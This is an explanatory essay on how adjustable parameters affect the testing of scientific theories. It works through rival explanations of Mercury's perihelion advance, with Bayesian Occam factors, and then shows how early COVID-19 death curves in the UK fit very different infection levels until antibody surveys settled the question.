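A defender of Vulcan can still suppose that it is invisible. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass* (2025) considers a small black hole in place of the planet. This would explain why the searches failed, but a black hole would pull on Venus, the Earth and Mars just as a planet would. The paper finds that the black hole's effects on these planets differ from those of general relativity, and that the difference is larger with the optimised values for Vulcan's orbit. It still leaves the hypothesis open until there are longer observations.

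The same mass would be harder to see if it were divided among many small bodies or spread out as dust. The free inputs are then the amount of matter and its position. Simon Newcomb's *The Elements of the Four Inner Planets* (1895) compared several such arrangements with slow changes in the orbits of all four inner planets, not just the motion of Mercury's perihelion. Newcomb tried a ring inside Mercury's orbit, a diffuse cloud like the one that reflects the zodiacal light (a faint glow in the night sky), and a ring outside Mercury's orbit. Only the outer ring agreed with the observations, and he called it "too improbable to be accepted". Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University, was still defending rings of matter in 1921. Jefferys and Berger report that Poor had made serious errors about how a ring would affect the other inner planets, and that Harold Jeffreys replied that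 there was not enough matter near the Sun.

A flattened Sun would also turn Mercury's orbit, and the free input is the amount of flattening. To produce 43 arcseconds, the Sun's equatorial diameter would have to exceed its polar diameter by about one part in 2,000. Seen from Earth, this is a difference of about one arcsecond in a disc 1,920 arcseconds across. Hall wrote that observations showed the Sun was almost exactly spherical, and Jefferys and Berger agree that nineteenth-century instruments would have detected enough flattening to explain Mercury's orbit.

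Hall suggested changing Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, attraction falls off as the square of the distance, so an isolated planet traces the same ellipse for ever. If the exponent is 2 + δ instead of 2, with δ very small, the perihelion moves forward by about πδ radians on each circuit. Mercury's unexplained advance is about 43 arcseconds a century, and the planet makes 415 circuits in that time, so the advance per circuit is 0.1035 arcseconds, or 0.0000005 radians. δ must therefore be 0.00000016, which gives Hall's exponent of 2.00000016.

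Even so tiny a change can be tested, because the same δ applies to every orbit. Hall expected any departure from Newton's law to appear first in fast-moving bodies such as Mercury and the Moon, and wrote that his solution "must be tried by comparison with observations". The Moon makes about 1,337 circuits of the Earth in a century, so under Hall's law its closest point to the Earth should move nearly 140 arcseconds a century further than under Newton's. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule this out.

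Each of the four proposals could therefore match Mercury, and for each the evidence against the matching value came from somewhere else.

### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, gives the extra advance per circuit as

6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²]

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. Astronomers already had all of these from other measurements. GM/c² is about 1.48 kilometres, so the top of the fraction comes to 27.8 kilometres, while a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million kilometres. The result is 0.1035 arcseconds per circuit, or 43.0 a century.

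The formula also applies to the other planets, and there it disagrees with Hall's law:

| Planet | Circuits a century | Extra advance with Hall's exponent (arcseconds a century) | Extra advance in general relativity (arcseconds a century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 415 | 43 | 43.0 |
| Venus | 163 | 17 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 100 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 53 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

A theory without an adjustable number can get the answer wrong, and an earlier version of Einstein's theory did. In 1913 he and Michele Besso used it to calculate Mercury's motion. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) examines their notes in detail, and *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) recounts what happened. Their first figure was 1,821 arcseconds a century, because they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large and the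 formula squares the mass. The corrected figure was 18. They looked for other effects that might make up the difference but did not find enough. The 1913 formula has 1.25π where the 1915 formula has 3π, and nobody could change the 1.25 without changing the theory.

### The price of an adjustable number

With the right adjustment, all these theories fit Mercury's orbit equally well. To compare them, Jefferys and Berger calculate the marginal likelihood of each, as in the coin example. They take their figures from Poor's paper against relativity. The measured excess is 41.6 arcseconds with a standard deviation of about 2.0, and the relativistic prediction is 42.9.

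If relativity is true, the measurement should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The curve's height at 41.6 is 0.16 per arcsecond.

They lump the adjustable rivals together as a "fudged Newtonian" theory, in which the true excess α could have had many values. It needs a prior for α, and they choose a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. Zero is the likeliest value because Newton's theory had worked so well elsewhere. The marginal likelihood averages over all the values:

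P(a | rival) = ∫ P(a | α) P(α) dα

where a is the measured excess. The spread of the prior and the spread of the measurement errors combine as √(50² + 2²) = 50.04, so the average is itself a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50.04. Its height at 41.6 is 0.0056. Dividing 0.16 by 0.0056 gives 28.6, so the measurement favours relativity by 28.6 to one.

At its best value, α = 41.6, the rival fits better, with a height of 0.199 rather than 0.16. Its marginal likelihood, 0.0056, is only about 1/35 of its height at that best value. The physicist David MacKay called this fraction the Occam factor, and wrote the marginal likelihood as the best fit multiplied by it. The measurement confines α to a range about 5 arcseconds wide (2.0 × √(2π)), and the prior puts a probability of 0.0056 on each arcsecond near 41.6, so that range holds only about 0.028, or 1/35, of the rival's prior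 probability. If the prior were flat from 0 to 100, the factor would be the ratio of the two widths, 5/100, which is the version that Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* derives.

A more accurate measurement makes the factor smaller. If the excess is 43.0 arcseconds with an error of 0.5, and the prior stays the same, relativity is ahead by about 145 to one, because the measurement rules out more of the values over which the rival spread its probability. Relativity was also at greater risk of being refuted. If Poor had reported 30 arcseconds with an error of 2.0, the same calculation would have favoured the rival by about 36 million to one.

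The odds on the theories after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by these ratios of marginal likelihoods (MacKay, 2003). Someone who put the odds against relativity at a thousand to one in 1915 would still put them at about 35 to one after seeing 41.6. MacKay points out that one may give simpler theories higher odds beforehand, but that this is unnecessary because the ratio already favours theories that make precise predictions.

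### Who chooses the width?

The result depends on the chosen width of 50 arcseconds. If the rival's prior is ten times as wide, its marginal likelihood falls to 0.0008 and the factor in favour of relativity rises from 28.6 to about 203. With a width of 5,000 arcseconds the factor would be about 2,000, and it grows without limit as the prior widens, even though the measurement and both theories stay the same. A very vague prior is therefore not a cautious one, because someone who wants the theory with no free input to win can make it win by claiming to know almost nothing about its rival.

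Jefferys and Berger defend the width of 50 with evidence from other planets. Anything that moved Mercury's perihelion by as much as 100 arcseconds a century would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars, and astronomers of the 1920s would have noticed. This independent constraint on α makes a width of 500 indefensible.

They also ask which prior would help the rival most. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the factor is never below 27.76, reached at a width of about 42. With a much narrower prior, the rival becomes almost the same as Newton's original theory and cannot reach 41.6. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and declines on both sides, the factor is at least about 15.

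Both limits assume that the excess could as easily have been negative as positive, and Jefferys and Berger apply this assumption only to theories for which it is true. Vulcan or a flattened Sun could only push the perihelion forward, so defenders of either theory could fairly put the whole prior on positive values. This doubles the probability near 41.6 and cuts the factor to about 14. A prior centred on 43 with a width of 2 would cut it to 1.3, but the only reason to choose such a prior is the measurement itself.

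Independent evidence can move the prior the other way. Costa scores the Vulcan hypothesis before and after the failed searches, using a measurement of 43 with an error of 0.5. Before the searches, with a prior width of 20, relativity leads by about 400 to one. Costa then treats the searches as a measurement of zero for Vulcan's effect, with an error of 5. This narrows the prior to a width of 4.85, which puts 43 nearly nine standard deviations out, and relativity's lead grows to more than 10¹⁷ to one. That figure should not be taken literally, because it depends on the far tail of a bell curve and on the assumed error of 5. With an error of 15, the lead would be about 15,000 to one. But the searches clearly increased the lead, because they excluded the value that Mercury required.

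Some statisticians distrust scoring one model against another. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts one of MacKay's examples of the razor but dislikes versions of it that choose among a list of separate models. He almost always wishes he were fitting a larger model, and says that larger models need larger prior distributions, which he had only recently begun to think about seriously. Fitting a larger model to Mercury's orbit would mean estimating the possible contributions of matter, the Sun's shape and a new law together, which is close to what physicists did in the 1960s.

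### A number that was already known

The 43 arcseconds had been in the literature for over fifty years when Einstein explained them. According to a view philosophers call predictivism, they therefore support his theory less than correctly predicting something new would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the modern dispute over this view to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar". Patrick Maher, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among those on Whewell's side.

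The calculation of 28.6 does not use dates. The probability of measuring 41.6 if relativity is true is the same whether the measurement came before or after the theory. The dates can still matter indirectly, because a theorist who knows the measured value can build it into the theory.

Maher illustrates this with a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another names all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have given the same list, but most of us would trust the second person more about the last toss, because 99 lucky guesses are far less likely than some reliable method we do not know about. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober make a similar point about overfitting. If we cannot see how somebody arrived at a theory, its success on data they did not use is a sign that they did not fit it too closely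 to the data they had. But Hitchcock and Sober argue that if we can inspect the theories and score them directly, knowing how somebody arrived at them adds nothing.

Elie Zahar and John Worrall were early advocates of judging evidence by whether scientists used it to construct the theory, which is now the usual test. Philosophers call evidence that wasn't used this way use-novel. To apply the test to free parameters, Worrall divides a theory into a core claim, which often leaves some numbers open, and further claims that fix them. His example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. An experimenter can work it out from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Assuming light is a wave, the bands support a particular wavelength, but they don't support the wave theory itself. If the same wavelength correctly predicts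 what happens with a single slit, that result does support the wave theory.

On this account, the 43 arcseconds determine how massive Vulcan must be if it exists, but they are not evidence that it does. They do support relativity, because the theory gives that figure without being adjusted to fit it.

Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's perihelion with a new theory of gravity, and he knew in 1913 that his current version fell short. Weinstein argues that he abandoned that version in 1915 mainly because he found that it failed for rotating systems, but that he connected this failure with Mercury. So Mercury's orbit may have influenced which theory he was willing to keep. Worrall's later work avoids this difficulty because his test is whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory, regardless of what the theorist had in mind, and Einstein's equations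 can be constructed without Mercury's orbit.

We can roughly estimate how much credit relativity loses if Einstein did choose between theories by their results for Mercury. If each theory he tried would have produced a random figure between 0 and 100 arcseconds, the chance of landing within one arcsecond of 43 would be 2 per cent for one theory and about 4 per cent for two. He would have needed about 34 attempts for an even chance, far more than his two versions, one of which was wrong by 25 arcseconds.

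Many philosophers object to considering the theorist at all when judging how well the evidence supports a theory. Jarrett Leplin wrote that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem to bear on how well supported the theory is. John Maynard Keynes thought the advantage of prediction was imaginary. He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the facts usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the theory stronger.

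Colin Howson put the argument in terms of probability. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, but one implies the evidence outright and the other has a parameter that must be set to fit it. The adjustable theory with its parameter set to the right value is a more specific claim than the theory with the parameter left open, so it cannot be more probable and is usually less so. If it starts out less probable than its rival, it remains so after the measurement, because both now imply the evidence. This is the Occam factor in another form. Before the measurement, only about 3 per cent of the adjustable theory's prior probability lay near 41.6.

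Old evidence is also a problem for probability theory. In the usual account, evidence supports a theory if learning it raises the theory's probability. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists in 1915 had known about the advance of Mercury's perihelion for years. Its probability was already 1, so it could not raise the probability of general relativity, and the theory's best-known success would not count as evidence for it. Howson answers that one should calculate as if the fact were not yet known, and considers this a straightforward solution within the ordinary theory. Bas van Fraassen suggested that the new evidence in 1915 was the discovery that the theory agreed with the old measurements. Weinstein finds this more reasonable but thinks the problem remains. Jefferys and Berger in effect follow Howson when they set a prior for the rival as if they had not seen the measured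 41.6 arcseconds per century. This requires imagining not knowing the result, so evidence about the other planets is a safer guide to the prior than anyone's recollection of what seemed plausible.

Scholars also disagree about whether scientists in practice give extra weight to new predictions, and *State of the field* reports that repeated evaluations of the main historical cases have not settled the question. Relativity did make an untested prediction, which Popper admired, that stars near the Sun would appear displaced. The 1915 theory predicted a displacement of 1.7 arcseconds, compared with 0.83 in the 1913 theory, and the eclipse observations of 1919 favoured the larger figure. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* notes that this result counted for more than Mercury in the early debates over the theory.

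### Brans-Dicke theory and the shape of the Sun

Relativity accounts for the whole of Mercury's excess only if nothing else contributes to it, and a flattened Sun would contribute. Physicists took up this possibility again in the 1960s, when interest in testing relativity revived. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a rival theory in which the strength of gravity is not the same everywhere but depends on an additional field produced by matter. The theory has one parameter, ω, and the larger it is, the closer the theory comes to general relativity. Mercury's extra advance is

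43 × (3ω + 4)/(3ω + 6)

arcseconds a century. With ω equal to 6, this is 39.4, well short of the 43.1 (give or take about half an arcsecond) that astronomers had measured.

In 1967 Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the Sun's equatorial radius exceeded its polar radius by 5 parts in 100,000. This is a tenth of the flattening that could have saved Newton's theory, but enough to move Mercury's perihelion by about 3.4 arcseconds a century. If they were right, relativity was in trouble and the new theory was not:

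| Theory | Advance due to gravity theory | Advance due to Sun's shape | Total (arcseconds a century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity, round Sun | 43.0 | 0 | 43.0 |
| General relativity, flattened Sun | 43.0 | 3.4 | 46.4 |
| Brans-Dicke with ω = 6, round Sun | 39.4 | 0 | 39.4 |
| Brans-Dicke with ω = 6, flattened Sun | 39.4 | 3.4 | 42.8 |

The Sun's flattening and the Brans-Dicke parameter ω can compensate for each other, so more accurate measurements of Mercury's perihelion alone could not have decided between relativity with a round Sun and Brans-Dicke theory with a flattened one. Relativity still had no parameter of its own, but its prediction for Mercury depended on the Sun's flattening, which had to be measured separately.

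The new theory could not match every possible result. If ω is positive, Mercury's advance must lie between two-thirds of Einstein's value and the full value, or about 29 to 43 arcseconds after subtracting the effect of the Sun's shape. The bending of light by the Sun, and the delay of radio signals passing close to it, must both lie between three-quarters of Einstein's values and the full values. The same ω has to fit all three measurements. If ω is 6, the bending and the delay should both be about 6 per cent smaller than relativity predicts.

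These predictions made it possible to set limits on ω without using Mercury. Radio signals exchanged with the Viking spacecraft at Mars agreed with relativity to about one part in 1,000, which in 1979 put ω above about 500. In 2003 Bruno Bertotti, Luciano Iess and Paolo Tortora published a measurement from the Cassini spacecraft that raised the lower limit to about 40,000. At that value, the two theories' predictions for Mercury's precession differ by less than a thousandth of an arcsecond a century.

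In 1975 Henry Hill and Robin Stebbins measured the Sun's flattening at about one part in 100,000, a fifth of Dicke and Goldenberg's figure. Later studies of the Sun's vibrations, which reveal how fast its interior rotates, put the flattening's contribution to Mercury's motion at about 0.03 arcseconds a century. Brans-Dicke theory can still agree with every observation if ω is large enough, because no measurement is precise enough to exclude every large value. But the values near 6, which had made the theory a different explanation of Mercury's orbit, are ruled out.

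## COVID-19 in March 2020: one death curve, many sizes of epidemic

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the same number of deaths could result from many infections with a low chance of dying or from fewer infections with a higher chance. By 19 March 2020 the United Kingdom had recorded 144 deaths. A group at the University of Oxford showed that a standard epidemic model could reproduce those deaths whether 36 per cent or 68 per cent of the country had already caught the virus. Nobody had yet measured the true share.

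### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick introduced the model in 1927. It divides a population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune. S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group, and they add up to 1.

An infected person would infect β others a day if everyone were susceptible. Since only a share S is susceptible, the number is βS. Infected people recover at a rate γ a day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. This gives three equations:

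change in S per day = −βSI

change in I per day = βSI − γI

change in R per day = γI

If β is 0.5 and infections last 4.5 days, then γ is 0.222. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, each infected person infects 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 others. This is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which equals β/γ. The number of infected people grows as long as βS is larger than γ. Each infection reduces S, and once S falls below 1/2.25, or 44 per cent, the number of infected people declines. By the end, about 85 per cent of the population has had the disease.

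In the model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and people don't change their behaviour as the disease spreads, so β, γ and the starting numbers determine the whole epidemic.

### What early data can show

While S is still close to 1, the second equation reduces to

change in I per day = (β − γ)I

so infections grow exponentially, as e^((β − γ)t). The speed of growth reveals the difference between the transmission rate and the recovery rate, but neither rate separately. Three diseases with the same early growth, doubling every 2.5 days, can have very different outcomes:

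| Infection lasts | β | γ | β − γ | R₀ | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.378 | 0.100 | 0.278 | 3.8 | 97% |
| 4.5 days | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 2.25 | 85% |
| 2 days | 0.778 | 0.500 | 0.278 | 1.6 | 62% |

Doctors can find out how long people stay infectious by following patients, which settles γ and therefore β. Early case counts still do not show how many infections go unrecorded. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (Trejo and Hengartner, 2022) shows that if health services detect a fixed share p of infections, the recorded number, pI, grows at the same rate as I. The recorded curve therefore has the same shape whether p is 5 per cent or 90 per cent.

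Even the growth rate is uncertain if the amount of testing changes. Platt, Parida and Zalloua (2021), in *Lies, Gosh Darn Lies, and not enough good statistics*, examined figures from New York State in March 2020, when testing was increasing fast. Positive tests doubled every 5.9 days by one estimate, while the share of tests that were positive doubled every 14.7 days.

Deaths are harder to miss than infections. If a fraction f of infected people die, after some delay, then

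total deaths by day t = population × f × share infected by day t minus the delay

The fraction f is the infection fatality ratio. The death count gives only f multiplied by the number of infections. In UnHerd's (2020) example, a new disease that has killed ten people may have infected 100,000 and killed one in 10,000 of them, or infected ten and killed them all.

While an epidemic is growing exponentially, halving f requires twice as many infections on every day to produce the same deaths, and an epidemic that started one doubling time earlier would have exactly that many. A modeller who does not know when the virus arrived can therefore choose almost any value of f and move the starting date to match.

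### The Oxford preprint

Lourenço, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need*, set out to explore this uncertainty. They used the equations for S and I above and added one for deaths:

deaths by day t = N × ρ × θ × z(t − ψ)

N is the population, 66.87 million for the UK. z is the share of people who have ever been infected, ρ the share at risk of severe disease, θ the chance that a severely ill person dies, and ψ the number of days from infection to death. The infection fatality ratio f is ρ times θ.

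They gave each input a prior, based where possible on earlier studies:

| Input | Prior |
|---|---|
| Date the virus arrived | Every date equally likely |
| Reproduction number, R₀ | Bell curve centred on 2.25 or on 2.75, standard deviation 0.025 |
| Infectious period | Bell curve centred on 4.5 days, standard deviation 1 |
| Infection to death, ψ | Bell curve centred on 17 days, standard deviation 2 |
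| Chance of dying if severely ill, θ | Bell curve centred on 14%, standard deviation 0.7 percentage points |
| Share at risk of severe disease, ρ | Skewed curve with a mean of 1% or 0.1% |

The table cites no earlier study for ρ. The text says only that the approach rests on the assumption that a very small proportion of people are at risk of an illness that would put them in hospital.

Lourenço and colleagues fitted the model to total UK deaths over the 15 days from the first recorded death on 5 March to 19 March. They stopped there so that control measures would not affect the figures. With ρ around 1 per cent, the estimated share of the UK already infected by 19 March was 36 per cent if R₀ was 2.25 and 40 per cent if it was 2.75. With ρ around 0.1 per cent and R₀ at 2.25, the share was 68 per cent. All three versions closely matched the deaths.

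A rough calculation shows how this happens. People who died by 19 March had mostly caught the virus by about 2 March, 17 days earlier. If 0.14 per cent of infected people die (1 per cent times 14 per cent), 144 deaths imply about 103,000 infections by 2 March, or 0.15 per cent of the population. If 0.014 per cent die, 144 deaths imply about a million infections, or 1.5 per cent. Deaths had risen from 1 to 144 in two weeks, doubling about every two days. Running the model forward from 2 March at that speed, with R₀ at 2.25, gives about 34 per cent infected by 19 March in the first case and 69 per cent in the second, close to the preprint's figures.

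Both cases were consistent with the deaths because those deaths came from infections up to 2 March, when at least 98 per cent of people were still susceptible in either case. Until then, both epidemics were growing exponentially. One was ten times larger than the other, but f cancelled out this difference in the death count. In the fitted model, the virus arrived a couple of days after the UK's first confirmed case if ρ was 1 per cent and four days before it if ρ was 0.1 per cent, so about six days of extra growth made up for a tenfold fall in the death rate.

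Lourenço and colleagues also ran the model with larger at-risk shares of 3 and 10 per cent. In *Has over half of the UK already been exposed to COVID-19?*, a bulletin for the COVID-19 Actuaries Response Group, the actuary Stuart McDonald reported that the 10 per cent run had only about 5 per cent of the country infected.

| At-risk share, ρ | Fatality ratio, ρ × 14% | Infections by 2 March | Share infected by 19 March | UK deaths if everyone caught it |
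|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 10,000 | about 5% | 936,000 |
| 1% | 0.14% | 103,000 | 36% or 40% | 94,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.014% | 1,030,000 | 68% | 9,400 |

The forecast depended heavily on ρ. If ρ was 0.1 per cent, the epidemic was nearly over and would kill fewer than 10,000 people, but if it was 10 per cent, the epidemic had hardly begun.

The preprint concluded that ρ had to be measured, and that an antibody survey could do it. The immune system makes antibodies during an infection and they stay in the blood for some time afterwards, so a blood test can find people who have recovered. Researchers could then calculate the fatality ratio from the number of deaths and the share of people already infected. University of Oxford's *New research stresses the urgent need for serologic testing* called this the key conclusion and explained that the deaths could equally come from a small risk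 group with many infections or a larger risk group with few infections.

### From a scenario to a headline

On 24 March the Financial Times ran the headline "Coronavirus may have infected half of UK population". According to Live Science's *Has half the UK already caught COVID-19?*, the Evening Standard, the Daily Mail and The Sun followed with 68 per cent. The Jakarta Post's *British study shows unknowns of COVID-19 spread* (2020) more accurately described the result as one possible outcome according to the models.

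The newspapers had reported 68 per cent as a finding about Britain, when it was the result for one value of ρ. The preprint's abstract had encouraged this by saying that the epidemics in the UK and Italy had "already led to the accumulation of significant levels of herd immunity". That was true when ρ was set to 1 or 0.1 per cent but not 10 per cent, so it depended on an input that the abstract said was unknown.

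Several epidemiologists made this point in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office. Simon Gubbins of the Pirbright Institute said the study presented scenarios consistent with the data, and the at-risk share "has to be assumed" because the analysis could not estimate it. James Wood thought the paper over-speculated. Paul Hunter objected more to the model itself, because people in a whole country do not mix at random. McDonald questioned the low values of ρ, the at-risk share. Almost half of England's over-65s had high blood pressure and nearly one in five had heart disease, so even if many of them were not vulnerable, it was hard to see how only 1 per cent of the population could be, let alone 0.1 per cent.

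There was already evidence against the 0.1 per cent setting. Live Science reported that more than one in 1,000 people in the Italian region of Lombardy had been in hospital with the disease, and the number was still rising. Italy had about 7,200 deaths when McDonald wrote, and at that setting it could have had no more than 8,400 even if every Italian caught the virus.

Researchers had swabbed every resident of several Italian villages at different stages of the outbreak, which gave evidence of infection levels that did not depend on deaths. *Covid-19*, an article by Sayburn in the BMJ, reported that Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London told a parliamentary committee on 25 March that these tests showed infection was nowhere near the level in the Oxford scenario.

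Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh suggested another test, using the virus's genetic diversity to date its arrival. This would have been a weak test of the fatality ratio, because a tenfold change in the ratio moved the arrival date by only about six days.

### Measuring the share infected

England ran a large antibody survey that summer, called REACT-2. *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* (Ward, Atchison and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers invited 315,000 adults, chosen at random from the health service's patient list, and posted finger-prick tests to about 122,000 who signed up. Between 20 June and 13 July 2020, 105,651 people completed the test, and 5,544 tested positive, or 5.6 per cent of the readable results.

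The test made mistakes in both directions. It detected 84.4 per cent of people known to have had the virus, and it wrongly gave a positive result for 1.4 per cent of blood samples taken before the pandemic. If a share p of the population has antibodies, the share testing positive should be 0.844p + 0.014(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.056 gives

p = (0.056 − 0.014) / (0.844 − 0.014) = 5.1 per cent

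People in poorer areas and from ethnic minorities were among those less likely to take part, and the sample had too few people from large districts. Ward and colleagues weighted the results to match the population and estimated that 6.0 per cent, or 3.36 million people, had been infected. Dividing 30,180 confirmed deaths by 3.36 million infections gives a fatality ratio of 0.90 per cent.

This is more than six times the 0.14 per cent behind the preprint's figures of 36 and 40 per cent, and 64 times the 0.014 per cent behind its 68 per cent. At 0.14 per cent, England's deaths would have required 21.6 million infections, or 38 per cent of its population, and at 0.014 per cent, 216 million, or nearly four times its population.

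If 14 per cent of severely ill people die, a fatality ratio of 0.90 per cent means that 6.4 per cent of people are at risk of severe illness. The prior centred on 1 per cent put the probability of a share that large at less than one in a billion, so the fits behind the headline figures had in effect ruled out the true value before using any data on deaths. The extra runs at 3 and 10 per cent did not rule it out. They correspond to fatality ratios of 0.42 and 1.4 per cent, on either side of the measured ratio.

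Correcting the fatality ratio still leaves the estimate too high. At 0.90 per cent, 144 deaths imply 16,000 infections by 2 March, and the same forward calculation gives about 9 per cent of the country infected by 19 March. REACT-2 found only 6 per cent in July, after the whole first wave. Gubbins had warned that treating a country as one well-mixed population overestimates how fast the virus spreads.

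Antibody surveys have errors too. Laboratory evaluation put the test's false-positive rate anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 per cent, so the share of people with antibodies, before weighting, could be anywhere from 6.0 down to 3.3 per cent. Some people never make enough antibodies to detect. Antibodies may also start to fade about 90 days after infection, and most of those infected had caught the virus in March and April. Missed infections would make the true fatality ratio lower than 0.90 per cent. But for 36 per cent of people to have caught the virus by 19 March, at least five in six of them would have had to test negative by July.

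Other choices raise the ratio. The survey reached few care home residents, so the calculation left out deaths in care homes. Including them, and counting all deaths above the normal number for the time of year, raises the ratio to as much as 1.58 per cent. The survey also excluded children, but the figure of 3.36 million infections is 6.0 per cent of the whole population, including children. Counting only people aged 15 and over gives 2.78 million infections and a ratio of about 1.1 per cent.

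The ratio also varies with age. It was 0.03 per cent for people aged 15 to 44 and 11.64 per cent for those over 75, so a national figure depends on who caught the disease. Ward and colleagues cite estimates of about 1 per cent for Spain, 2 per cent for Italy and 0.38 per cent for a German community, all well above 0.14 per cent.

### When the rest of the curve helps

Researchers can learn more from an epidemic curve as it grows longer. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated outbreaks with known inputs and measured how much a researcher would learn from daily counts. They gave each input a prior and calculated how much more probable the counts made its true value.

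The simulated researcher learned the growth rate by far the fastest. After five days of data, its true value was more than 25 times as probable as before. But the transmission rate, the recovery rate and the share of people susceptible at the start could still vary together, as long as their combined effect on growth stayed the same. As the curve bent towards its peak, the researcher could narrow down the peak's height and date. The recovery rate became clear only after the peak, because infections then decline mainly as people recover. R₀ and the final size of the outbreak depend on the individual inputs, so the researcher learned them late and poorly. Milder outbreaks were harder to learn from, and Case and colleagues point out that this makes the effect of control measures harder to estimate when they work well.

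The bend in the curve can also show how many infections go unrecorded. Trejo and Hengartner show that once an epidemic has infected a good part of the susceptible population, both the transmission rate and the recorded share of infections become identifiable. If a curve peaks after 10 per cent of the population has been recorded as infected, and R₀ implies that the peak should come at 50 per cent, then about one infection in five was recorded. The same reasoning applies to deaths, which are in effect a recorded fraction f of infections. If people had gone on behaving as before, later deaths would have shown which version of the Oxford model was right.

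This reasoning requires that everyone was susceptible at the start. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* (Bergström, Favero and Britton, 2026) drops that assumption. Its model has three unknown inputs: the transmission rate β, the share p of infections that are reported, and the share π of people who were already immune. It takes the recovery rate as known from other studies.

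Let C be the number of reported cases so far, as a share of the population. The true number of infections is C/p, so the share still susceptible is 1 − π − C/p. Each infected person therefore infects

β(1 − π) − (β/p) × C

people a day. The first term is the rate at the start, and β/p is how quickly the rate falls as reported cases accumulate. Reported cases can show these two quantities and nothing else, however long the epidemic lasts and however perfect the records. Two numbers cannot fix three inputs.

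In the paper's main example, β is 1.9, 40 per cent of infections are reported and 30 per cent of people are already immune. This gives 1.33 for the starting rate and 4.75 for β/p. Other combinations give exactly the same reported curve:

| Already immune, π | Share reported, p | β (equal to R₀ here) | Share who must be immune to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 30% | 40% | 1.9 | 47% |
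| 50% | 56% | 2.66 | 62% |

β equals R₀ because the paper measures time in infectious periods. (For the case of no prior immunity, the paper prints a β of 1.14 and a reported share of 24 per cent, but these do not satisfy its own theorem.) Anyone who wrongly assumes that nobody was immune would fit the curve perfectly and conclude that vaccinating a quarter of the population would be enough to stop the disease in a population with no immunity, when it would take nearly half.

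In simulations, a modest survey solves the problem. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics in a population of 10,000 and tested 1,000 random people for immunity at the start of each. Combining the results with reported cases gave an average R₀ estimate of 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.09, close to the true value of 1.9. Testing 1,000 people at the peak instead, to find what share of current infections had been reported, gave an average of 1.82 with a standard deviation of 0.29. This estimate was less precise because far fewer people are infected at any one moment than were immune at the start.

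The simulations assume a fixed reporting share and no change in behaviour, but neither assumption held in the UK in 2020. After the government announced a national lockdown on 23 March, a flattening death curve could mean either that the virus was running out of people to infect or that people were meeting less. The death curve alone could not separate these explanations, although the antibody survey could. Uncertainty about how much one unknown offsets another can last much longer than an epidemic, as it has for climate sensitivity and the cooling effect of aerosols.

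### Checking identifiability before fitting

Researchers can find some of these problems before collecting data, because structural identifiability depends only on the model's equations and on what they plan to measure. In the Oxford model, for example, the share of people at risk (ρ) and their chance of dying (θ) appear only as a product, so even a perfect record of deaths could not determine either one separately.

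Software can check which inputs the data determine in models too complicated to check by eye. *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (Liyanage, Saucedo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with a few lines of free code that specify the model and the observed quantity. Its first example adds a stage for people who have caught the disease but are not yet infectious. If only new infections are observed, the data determine how long each stage lasts, but the transmission rate and the population size cannot be separated. If the starting number of people in each group is also known, the data determine all the inputs.

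The check takes little effort compared with fitting a model and basing policy on the result, but Liyanage and colleagues write that epidemiologists still underuse it. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reviewed published models and found that the transmission and recovery rates were identifiable in only about two-thirds of them. The other models could still help estimate whatever their data did determine. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* says people skip the check because interpreting the results takes some mathematics and because large models can require a lot of computing.

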